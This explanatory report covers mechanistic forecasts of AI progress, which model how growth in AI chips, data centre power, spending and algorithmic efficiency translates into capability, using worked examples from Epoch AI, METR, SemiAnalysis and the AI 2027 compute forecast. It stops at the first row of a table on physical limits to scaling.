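# Mechanistic AI forecasting models: how data centre growth and algorithmic progress are used to predict AI capabilities

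## What is a mechanistic forecast of AI progress?

A mechanistic forecast of AI progress predicts when AI will reach a given level of capability by modelling the causes of progress. The forecaster estimates how much computing power AI developers will have, how fast researchers will learn to use it better, and how much capability the two will produce together, then calculates dates from those estimates. Most such forecasts aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Some aim at a narrower, earlier milestone, such as AI that can take over all of a company's programming. The approach is older than the current AI industry. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), itself a mechanistic forecast, lists the roboticist Hans Moravec as a forerunner because he used the brain's computing speed in 1988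 to predict AGI for 2010.

### Surveys, trend lines and causes

A simpler way to get a date is to ask experts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review such surveys in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. When the 2023 surveyors asked about the full automation of labour instead, the median was 2116.

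An expert survey can cover any milestone, even one with no data, and it draws on knowledge that nobody has put into equations. But it gives a date without the reasoning behind it, so a reader who expects a chip shortage can't adjust the date to account for it. Experts also disagree widely. In a 2025 panel, one quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it a 30% chance.

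Extending a trend has the advantage of relying on observation. The best-known example uses the time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and this trend is easy to extend. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, considers extrapolation often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already performs at some minimal level. For tasks that AI cannot yet do, which have no trend to extend, Erdil prefers to reason from the resources that a task should require. A 2016 magazine table of important AI capabilities illustrates the problem, since it omits programming, mathematics and image generation.

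A trend line also leaves out what causes the trend. Computing power and the time horizon both grew exponentially over the same years. If growth in computing power slows, a forecaster can't tell from the line how much the trend should slow. AI Futures Project lists three effects that a plain extrapolation misses. Slower growth in inputs such as computing power would slow the trend, while AI that speeds up AI research would accelerate it. The trend may also accelerate without help from AI if each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before.

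A mechanistic model can give each effect its own term. Sarma and colleagues praise such models for their "mechanistic structure grounded in measurable physical quantities" and for making forecasters state assumptions that others can dispute. They also note that modest changes to one uncertain parameter can shift the forecast by decades, and that nobody has systematically replicated the two most influential early models. The AI Futures Model's developers say that only some of its parameter values rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

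Mechanistic forecasts still rely on extrapolation. Forecasters extrapolate inputs such as chip supply and research spending, which they expect to be easier to predict than AI's abilities. For the last step, from inputs to abilities, some still rely on trends in benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test tasks).

### The causal chain

The models differ in detail but share most of one chain of causes:

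1. Investment buys chips, and the data centres that house and power them.
2. Developers divide the resulting computing power, or "compute", among training new models, running research experiments and running finished models.
3. Research raises algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a unit of training compute yields.
4. Training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute.
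5. A further assumption converts effective compute into capability.
6. Capable AI may then do part of the research, which speeds up step 3.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) combines steps 4 and 5 into a single equation, Y = F(AC), where C is training compute, A is the algorithmic multiplier, Y is the time horizon, and F is the function that relates AC to Y. Almost every dispute about these forecasts is about how C or A will change, or about the shape of F.

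Data is missing from the list. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name it as a third driver beside compute and algorithms, and report that training datasets have grown by an average of 2.5x a year. The AI Futures Model has no separate term for data, which amounts to assuming that data progress keeps pace with algorithmic progress. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, guesses that modelling data properly would make the forecast dates a little later. Epoch AI, a research group that collects many of the field's statistics, gives an older argument for leaving data out in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. If developers split a training budget optimally between a larger model and more text, the amount of data they need grows only about half as fast as compute, so compute should run short first.

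### Computing power and its uses

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train a model, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. An H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a reference, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, though chips in a real training run reach only a fraction of their peak. At a third of peak speed, nearly 10,000 H100s would need a year to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP.

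Because developers use many kinds of chip, analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the TPU chips that Google uses, which Epoch AI counts as 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, put the world's cumulative total above 15 million. The conversion is less accurate for running models than for training them, because running them depends on memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed. Epoch AI has built a separate index for running models. Much of the industry rents its compute, so Epoch AI also counts what a company uses separately from what it owns, as its *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains.

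The three uses of compute affect different steps in the chain. Training compute counts directly towards effective compute. Researchers use experiment compute to test ideas, which improves algorithmic efficiency. Inference compute runs the finished models, which brings in revenue, and a developer can also use more of it per question to get better answers.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went on the final training runs of released models. The shares for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data generation and unreleased models. Experiments leave chips idle more often than large training runs do, so their share of FLOP is probably somewhat lower than their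 share of spending. Even so, a forecaster who tracks only the famous training runs misses most of the compute that developers buy.

### Effective compute: a worked example

Mechanistic forecasts centre on compute because of regularities called scaling laws. During training, a language model predicts pieces of text, and its "loss" measures how wrong the predictions are. Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that loss falls as a power law when developers add compute, data and model size, and Hoffmann and colleagues refined the result in 2022. In a power law, each doubling of the input brings the same fractional improvement. The pattern has held across several orders of magnitude, which makes the loss of a planned model fairly predictable. However, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that simple scaling laws break down in some cases. Forecasters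 also cannot tell from a lower loss alone which tasks a model will be able to do.

If algorithmic efficiency doubles, half the training compute gives the same result. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 but which scores higher on a range of benchmarks. Effective compute counts such gains as if they were extra hardware. A developer with ten times the compute of a base year, and algorithms three times as efficient, has thirty times the effective compute. A single multiplier is a poor representation of some new algorithms, because they make possible things that no realistic amount of compute would have achieved with the old ones.

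Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their yearly growth factors multiply too. If training compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, effective compute grows 12x a year, or 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728x over three years.

Now suppose one of the two slows to half its rate. Because this growth compounds, it makes sense to halve it on a logarithmic scale, by halving the number of doublings per year. Growth of 4x a year is two doublings, so half that rate is one doubling, or 2x a year. Growth of 3x a year is about 1.58 doublings, so half that rate is about 1.73x a year.

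| Case | Training compute, per year | Algorithmic efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | After three years | Time to reach 1,728x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at full rate | 4x | 3x | 12x | 1,728x | 3 years |
| Compute growth halves | 2x | 3x | 6x | 216x | 4.2 years |
| Algorithmic growth halves | 4x | 1.73x | 6.9x | 333x | 3.9 years |
| Both halve | 2x | 1.73x | 3.5x | 42x | 6 years |

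Halving the annual growth factor of compute cuts the three-year total by seven eighths but delays reaching 1,728x by only a little over a year. Forecasts of dates are therefore less sensitive to growth rates than forecasts of quantities.

But the second row may be too optimistic, because it treats algorithmic progress as independent of compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments are the bottleneck in algorithmic research. If they are right, a lasting slowdown in all of a developer's compute slows algorithmic progress in the same proportion after a short lag, and the last row applies.

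The example's rates are close to published ones. Genewein and colleagues use annual growth rates of 1.5x for compute per dollar, 2.5x for investment in hardware, and 3x for algorithmic improvement. The first two multiply to 3.75x, near the example's 4x, and all three multiply to 11.25x. They round this down to about 10x a year as a conservative figure, and apply it to the world's whole stock of AI hardware as well as to single training runs. Over three years, 10x a year compounds to 1,000x, compared with 1,728x at the example's 12x a year. Over ten years, the totals are 10 billion and about 62 billion, a sixfold difference.

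Other inputs give faster growth. The *International AI Safety Report* puts growth in training compute at about 5x a year and growth in algorithmic efficiency at 2x to 6x. Multiplying the two gives combined growth of 10x to 30x a year, or 1,000x to 27,000x over three years. Nearly all of that spread comes from the estimate of algorithmic efficiency.

### From effective compute to capability

Capability has no natural unit, and it need not rise in proportion to effective compute. Forecasters mostly measure it on one of two scales.

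The time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. According to its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to carry out software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI on more than a hundred such tasks and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to how long a task takes humans. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the stricter 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

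A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which the AI often finishes much faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Unlike most paid work, the tasks are self-contained and easy to score. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is a problem for forecasts that depend on horizons of months.

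Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure that combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. This makes old and new models comparable even when no single benchmark is both easy enough for the old ones and hard enough for the new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), which is 50% when capability equals difficulty. Epoch AI estimates these values together from benchmark scores alone, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates or compute, so forecasters can compare the index with compute without circular reasoning.

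It is harder to say how much capability one point on the index represents. A model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 index points on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, but over about 35 on another benchmark, WeirdML. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

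The choice of scale affects what a forecast seems to show. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether steady exponential growth in effective compute could bring linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or something in between. Whitfill and colleagues argue for a power law between effective compute and the time horizon because both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025.

All of this becomes less certain if AI starts to do a large share of AI research. Better models would then produce better algorithms, which would produce better models, and the growth rate could rise. Whitfill and colleagues' main model excludes this feedback loop by assuming that extra research labour, human or AI, does nothing to relieve the shortage of compute for experiments. The loop is central to the AI Futures Model. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to eventually lower the growth rate again in any finite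 system, but nobody knows at what level of capability that would happen.

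## How do forecasters project the growth of AI chips and data centres?

Nobody publishes an official total of the world's AI computing power, so forecasters estimate it from chip sales, from the data centres that house the chips, or from the money that companies plan to spend. Sales figures cover only the past. Data centres under construction indicate growth over the next two or three years. Investment plans extend further ahead but are the easiest to change.

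### Counting from chip sales

Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing power, so its sales matter most. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales database, analysts start with Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue and split it among chip models, mostly using the company's comments to investors. They then divide each part by an estimated price to estimate how many chips were sold. Nvidia rarely discloses prices, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that it had earned $100 billion from 4 million Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100. That is an average of $25,000 per chip.

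Huang's figures also provide a check on the revenue method. Nvidia had shipped 3 million of its next-generation Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding sales to China. The method gave 2.54 million, about 15% too low. For Hopper it gave 4.3 million, slightly too high.

Other companies disclose less. Google gets its TPU chips through Broadcom, so analysts estimate the number of TPUs from Broadcom's revenue and an estimate of what each chip costs to make. Estimates for Huawei combine figures from outside analysts. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% confidence intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate, and the figures for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least certain.

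Chips also take time to start running after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, or 12 million if they take six. The sales count does not subtract chips that owners have retired, but this matters little while most of the stock is under two years old.

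### Counting from individual sites

A large data centre's cooling units, backup generators and electrical substation are usually visible from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database describes how analysts find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, then estimate their power from the cooling equipment. They multiply the number of cooling units by the capacity of each, which they infer from features such as fan size, and divide by an allowance for heat that does not come from the computers. At one Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the capacity given in a permit.

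Analysts make separate estimates of power from permits for diesel generators and gas turbines. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the analysts settled on 147 MW. They then work out how many chips that power can support. They often have to guess the type of chip from the owner's recent purchases.

Product specifications suggest that a cooling system's true capacity could be double or half the estimate, although the analysts expect 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. They once calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for a Microsoft building because they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Some Amazon data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Small sites are easy to miss. In December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30% to 79%.

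Site counts can support forecasts because data centres take time to build. The database includes a planned data centre only if construction has started and completion seems likely. Forecasts of computing capacity also depend on the chips installed at each site. Epoch AI projects that power for the computers at Google's Omaha site will grow from 237 MW to 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, while their capacity rises from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents. Power grows 1.7x and computing capacity 4.5x, so most of the projected growth in capacity depends on which chips Google installs.

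### Counting from investment plans

Forecasts based on investment plans require the most assumptions. One example is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Microsoft had announced $80 billion of AI spending for 2025. Dean assumed that 70% of this would go on AI servers, up from an estimated 55% of its spending the year before, which gave $56 billion. Dean also assumed a price of $23,000 per H100-equivalent, so Microsoft would gain 2.4 million of them.

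The same reasoning works for the whole industry. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown about 70% a year, and AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates imply that purchases of computing power grow about 2.2x a year (1.7 × 1.3). Epoch AI estimates that the capacity newly installed in 2025 was 2.7x that installed in 2024, so this calculation was too low for that year.

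Forecasts over longer periods can instead be too high. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the largest training run from the cost of its chips, the amount of computing a dollar buys, and the length of the run. The researchers found that all the projected runs together would need an unreasonable amount of power in 2030. They lowered their investment figures, partly by judgement, but still projected a $200 billion computing cluster in 2030.

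Lists of proposed projects have a similar weakness. Greenstein (2026), in *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, discusses an economics paper with a scenario in which the United States builds 188 GW of data centres by 2032 for nearly $9 trillion. The paper relies on a consulting firm's records of thousands of planned and actual projects. Greenstein objects that it explores how the country might finance such a boom without estimating how likely the boom is. Greenstein considers half the spending plausible.

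### Why total capacity is set to grow more slowly

Epoch AI finds that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, but that the capacity added each quarter has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024. That is down from roughly 6x in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for H100 chips.

The total is the sum of past additions. While additions grew very fast from a small base, each year's new chips far outnumbered the existing ones. If additions now grow at a steady 2.5x a year, the total must eventually grow at 2.5x a year too. A simple projection illustrates this, starting from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The total is estimated to have tripled that year, so about 13 million of these were new.

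| Year | Added (millions of H100-equivalents) | Total sold by year end (millions) | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0x |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7x |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 2.6x |
| 2028 | 208 | 345 | 2.5x |

The slowdown may already be visible. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the past year's growth in computing capacity at 2.6x. There are also signs that additions of capacity are slowing further, but they are not statistically significant. Buyers may have been waiting for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

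Growth at the largest individual sites has been faster. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (about 3.3x a year). The record for power has doubled every ten months (about 2.3x a year). Capacity has grown faster than power because chips now do more computation per watt.

The training compute of the largest language models has grown faster still, at 4x to 5x a year. Many mechanistic forecasts depend on this growth rate more than any other, but it is also one of the least current. Data on the leading closed models is sparse after early 2025 because their developers keep the details private.

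### From one gigawatt to a training run

Builders describe the size of data centres in gigawatts, which forecasters have to convert into FLOP. The conversion depends on how much power each chip needs, how fast it runs, and how much of that speed a training run can use.

OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 GW of data centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses chip specifications to convert this to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1,120 watts each, including cooling and other equipment. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending gives a broadly similar result.

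Epoch AI uses a speed of 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second, which is the H100's peak in 8-bit arithmetic. This is about twice the chip's speed in the more precise 16-bit arithmetic. Dean assumes that a run achieves 40% of peak speed, a share known as utilisation.

| Input | Value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1 GW | 1 billion watts |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 1,120 watts | about 895,000 H100-equivalents |
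| Peak speed of each | 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second | 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP per second |
| Utilisation | 40% | 7.1 × 10^20 FLOP per second |
| Length of run | 100 days (8.64 million seconds) | 6 × 10^27 FLOP |

A gigawatt could therefore support a training run about 60 times the size of a 10^26 FLOP run. xAI's Grok 3 was probably the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025.

The answer depends on the chips. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and the whole facility needs 2 to 2.5 times as much power as its chips, so a gigawatt of H100s would produce only 4 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Dean expected chips made in 2027 to need 550 watts per H100-equivalent, including the facility's overheads, so a gigawatt of those would produce about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP. Training in 16-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would halve the total. A forecaster who knows the exact power capacity could still be wrong about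 the FLOP by a factor of two or three.

### How much capacity will open in 2027?

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, expects 2027 to be a record year for data centre construction. It had forecast that companies would add 43 GW of capacity worldwide that year. Brad Gerstner, an investor at Altimeter, called this too aggressive and guessed about 25 GW, based on a "hunch". In October 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) responded in *Datacenters 2027* by raising the firm's forecast to about 50 GW.

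Their main evidence is 40 campuses with more than 24 GW in advanced construction, all due in 2027. Most are more than halfway finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already in place. The firm also tracks several hundred other sites at an advanced stage, and says its forecast already allows for delays. Customers have signed just under $1 trillion of binding leases in 2026. Gerstner would be right only if many of the 40 campuses opened late, or if almost no other sites opened on time.

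The forecast's weakness is that outsiders cannot check most of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its site model to companies rather than publishing it. Building 50 GW would also be unusual, since by SemiAnalysis's own comparison that is about as much as the world had built in total by the end of 2024.

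Spending provides a rough cross-check. A gigawatt of AI data centre typically costs about $30 billion, including the chips, according to Epoch AI. At that price, 25 GW would cost $750 billion and 50 GW $1.5 trillion. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year. Spending would then have to rise by about 50% in 2027 to pay for 50 GW, which is less than the recent growth of 70% a year. The cost would be lower if some of the new buildings were for ordinary computing, or opened before their owners had filled them with chips.

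The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, seems far more cautious. In November 2026, it projected that power demand from AI data centres would double by 2030, an increase about the size of Great Britain's demand (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). The IEA also counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of about 50 GW, whereas SemiAnalysis's 50 GW is all the capacity that the firm expects to open in a single year.

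The sources disagree partly because some measure demand, the electricity that data centres draw, while others measure capacity, the most they could draw. A site that opens in December 2027 adds its full capacity to that year's total but hardly any demand. SemiAnalysis compares its figure with the whole data centre market, so the figure appears to include non-AI capacity.

| Source | Projection | What it measures |
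|---|---|---|
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | 43 GW, then about 50 GW, added in 2027 | New data centre capacity worldwide, apparently including non-AI sites |
| Brad Gerstner | About 25 GW added in 2027 | The same capacity |
| IEA, as Morales reports | Doubling by 2030 | Power demand of AI data centres |
| Dean | From 29 GW at the end of 2026 to 62 GW at the end of 2027 | Power that all AI chips and their facilities need |
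| Paper that Greenstein discusses | 188 GW build-out by 2032 | US data centres of all kinds |

These definitions probably cannot explain the whole gap. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) compares AI's power use in mid-2026 to New York state's peak demand of about 31 GW. Doubling that by 2030 would add about 31 GW over several years, only slightly more than the 40 campuses are due to add in 2027 alone. Ostrovsky also reports that data centre power requirements have recently doubled about every year.

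For compute forecasts, the dispute over 2027 is about whether recent growth in chip sales can continue. In the projection above, buyers add 83 million H100-equivalents in 2027. At Dean's figure of 550 watts each, these chips would need about 46 GW, close to SemiAnalysis's forecast. With only 25 GW, buyers could power about 45 million, and the world total would grow about 1.9x instead of 2.6x. Owners could reduce the shortfall by putting new chips into old buildings, as the projection for Omaha assumes.

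### Why the world total does not set the largest training run

The five best-resourced AI developers, including the laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of that power at the end of 2025, but they rent much of their share out or use it for other purposes, such as choosing which advertisements to show. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working capacity. Anthropic probably had over a million H100-equivalents and xAI 600,000 to 700,000.

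Each developer then divides its share among several uses, and final training runs usually get only a small part of it. But a developer can devote more of its chips for a few months to training an important model.

The following figures use the same speed, utilisation and 100 days as the one-gigawatt example:

- All 16 million H100-equivalents working at the end of 2025 could perform about 1.1 × 10^29 FLOP.
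- OpenAI's 1.7 million could perform about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP.
- A fifth of OpenAI's chips could perform about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

The last figure is almost 50 times smaller than the first. Forecasters have much better data on the world total than on the shares they use to get from that total to the size of a training run.

Changes in those shares also explain how the largest runs can grow faster than the world's stock of chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute had been growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Companies' computing power cannot grow faster than the world's total indefinitely. Suppose two companies together start with 20% of the total and grow 4x a year while the total grows 3x. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, they could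 grow only slightly faster than the total.

Power projections show the same division. Modern Power Systems reports that EPRI, an electricity research institute, and its co-authors estimate that the largest training run could need more than 4 GW by 2030. They expect total US power capacity for AI to exceed 50 GW, so the largest run would use less than a tenth of it.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

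Dean's April 2025 forecast combines all these steps, starting with production. Dean assumed that chips would become 1.35x as efficient each year, in line with a historical trend, and that factories would increase production 1.65x a year. Dean based the production figure mainly on the supply of high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that connects memory to processors. Dean expected both to expand 2x a year, then reduced this to allow for more difficult manufacturing. Multiplying the efficiency and production rates gives growth of about 2.25x a year in the world total, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

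Dean then expected the leading company's share of the total to grow 1.5x a year, so its computing power would grow 3.4x a year. By the end of 2027, it would have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents and use about 10 GW. OpenAI's plans for 2027 are similar in size. The company would use about 35% of its compute for experiments and 20% for producing synthetic training data. Training runs and outside customers would each get about 20%, leaving 5% to 10% for running the AIs that do its research.

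Later estimates suggest that Dean's hardware forecast was slightly too low. Dean added up chips as manufacturers shipped them, so total sales are the fairest comparison.

| Quantity | Dean, April 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World total, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million |
| World total, end of 2026 | 40 million | About 53 million, if additions grow 2.5x |
| Power for AI | 15 GW at the end of 2025, 29 GW at the end of 2026 | About 31 GW in mid-2026 |
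| AI data centre spending in 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | About 1.6 million, at 3.4x growth from 460,000 | About 1.7 million |

The difference at the end of 2025 is well within the error of the sales count. The difference for 2026 is larger, but the later figure is an extrapolation. The mid-2026 power estimate is firmer evidence that the build-out was ahead of the forecast, because it puts AI data centres at the level Dean forecast for the end of the year.

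These comparisons test only the forecasts of how many chips exist and who has them, which Dean considered relatively well informed. Dean warned that the forecast of how the leading company would divide its compute depended far more on the scenario's rapid AI progress. Developers publish very little about this division, so it remains the hardest part to check.

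## What could slow the build-out, and when?

Developers have increased training compute mainly by spending more on it. Spending cannot keep growing at its recent rate for long, and equipment shortages could slow the build-out even while money is available.

### The cost of continuing the trend

Training compute grows when developers spend more or when each dollar buys more FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, and that training costs have grown 3.5x a year. Performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2x a year, close to the observed 5x, although the figures cover different periods. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth. If spending stopped rising, training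 compute would double about every 1.7 years instead of every five months.

Spending used to grow more slowly. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that training costs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, they forecast that the largest training runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027.

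Performance per dollar has grown unevenly. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the combined peak performance of all chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. The 90% confidence interval for its growth runs from 36% to 66% a year. Performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the overall trend depends heavily on one change of chip generation. The figure is also based on purchase prices, and rents can move in the opposite direction. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting a chip for an hour had risen about 30% that year because supply was tight.

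To see how long spending could grow at 3.5x a year, suppose the largest training run of 2026 costs $500 million. This figure is a guess, but *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) is consistent with it, putting the record in the hundreds of millions. These costs cover only the share of the hardware's working life that the run uses, so buying the chips costs several times more.

| Year | Cost of the largest run | Comparison |
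|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.5 billion | |
| 2027 | $1.8 billion | |
| 2028 | $6.1 billion | |
| 2029 | $21 billion | Nearly OpenAI's annualised revenue in February 2026 ($25 billion) |
| 2030 | $75 billion | More than Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026 ($47 billion) |
| 2031 | $263 billion | |
| 2032 | $919 billion | Nearly the whole world's AI investment in 2026 (about $1 trillion a year) |
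| 2033 | $3.2 trillion | A tenth of US GDP (about $33 trillion) |
| 2035 | $39 trillion | More than US GDP |

Starting from $250 million instead would delay the date in each row by only about seven months. Revenue will grow too, and Anthropic's has recently grown much faster than 3.5x a year. But if it grew 3.5x a year from May 2026, it would pass $2 trillion in 2029 and $7 trillion, a fifth of today's US economy, in 2030.

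The trend would probably break before 2032, because developers also have to pay for experiments. Final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. At that share, a $75 billion run in 2030 would imply about $780 billion in research and development compute spending at a single company. A developer could delay the break by spending a larger share on final runs.

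The same limit applies to the whole industry. Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow 4x a year only if total purchases of compute grow as fast. With performance per dollar rising 1.49x a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7x a year instead of the recent 1.7x. At that rate, it would rise from $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of world output, to about $19 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

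### Longer waits between investment and returns

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth would slow before developers reached such sums. Nobody knows how much a model trained with a hundred times more compute would earn, and a wrong guess could waste hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors would therefore probably prefer to scale up perhaps tenfold at a time, and to see what the newly released models earn before deciding whether to continue.

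Each step involves a lead time, the wait between planning a project and releasing the model it produces. Larger projects run into slower obstacles.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre and its power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
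| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Have a new chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. Longer lead times mean fewer chances to observe returns and reinvest, so growth slows. OpenAI's compute was worth about $15 billion at the time and was growing 2.2x a year. Extrapolating that growth gave a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but accounting for longer lead times moved it to around 2035.

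In a simplified calculation, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years at 2.2x a year. If waiting adds one year to the first tenfold increase and two years to the next, growth falls to 1.8x a year and then to 1.6x. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the same essay also gives a delay of eight months per tenfold increase and calls four months plausible. With a four-month delay, growth during the first tenfold increase would still be about 2x a year.

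Investors sometimes wait for results before they commit more money, but not always. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion in 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. But Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan. Lenders arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped. They are releasing the money for chips in about 16 stages, which depend on equipment deliveries rather than evidence of returns.

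Investors can also learn about demand before a new site opens. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 on existing capacity, while the next sites were still under construction. The steps can overlap, which weakens the argument that each must wait for the one before.

Events since 2025 have not matched the predicted slowdown. Compute spending at both OpenAI and Anthropic has grown faster than 2.2x a year, and Anthropic's reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Some construction has also sped up. In 2025, Epoch AI said Meta's Hyperion site would open in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects the site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Chip factory construction has not sped up in the same way, so the lead-time argument now applies mainly to chip factories.

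### What the 2024 study of physical limits found

Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could physically keep growing 4x a year. The researchers estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow in 2030. For electricity and chips, they projected the total supply and guessed what share one developer could devote to a single run.

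| Limit | Largest run possible in 2030 | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP | 2 to 45 GW for a run spread across several US sites |
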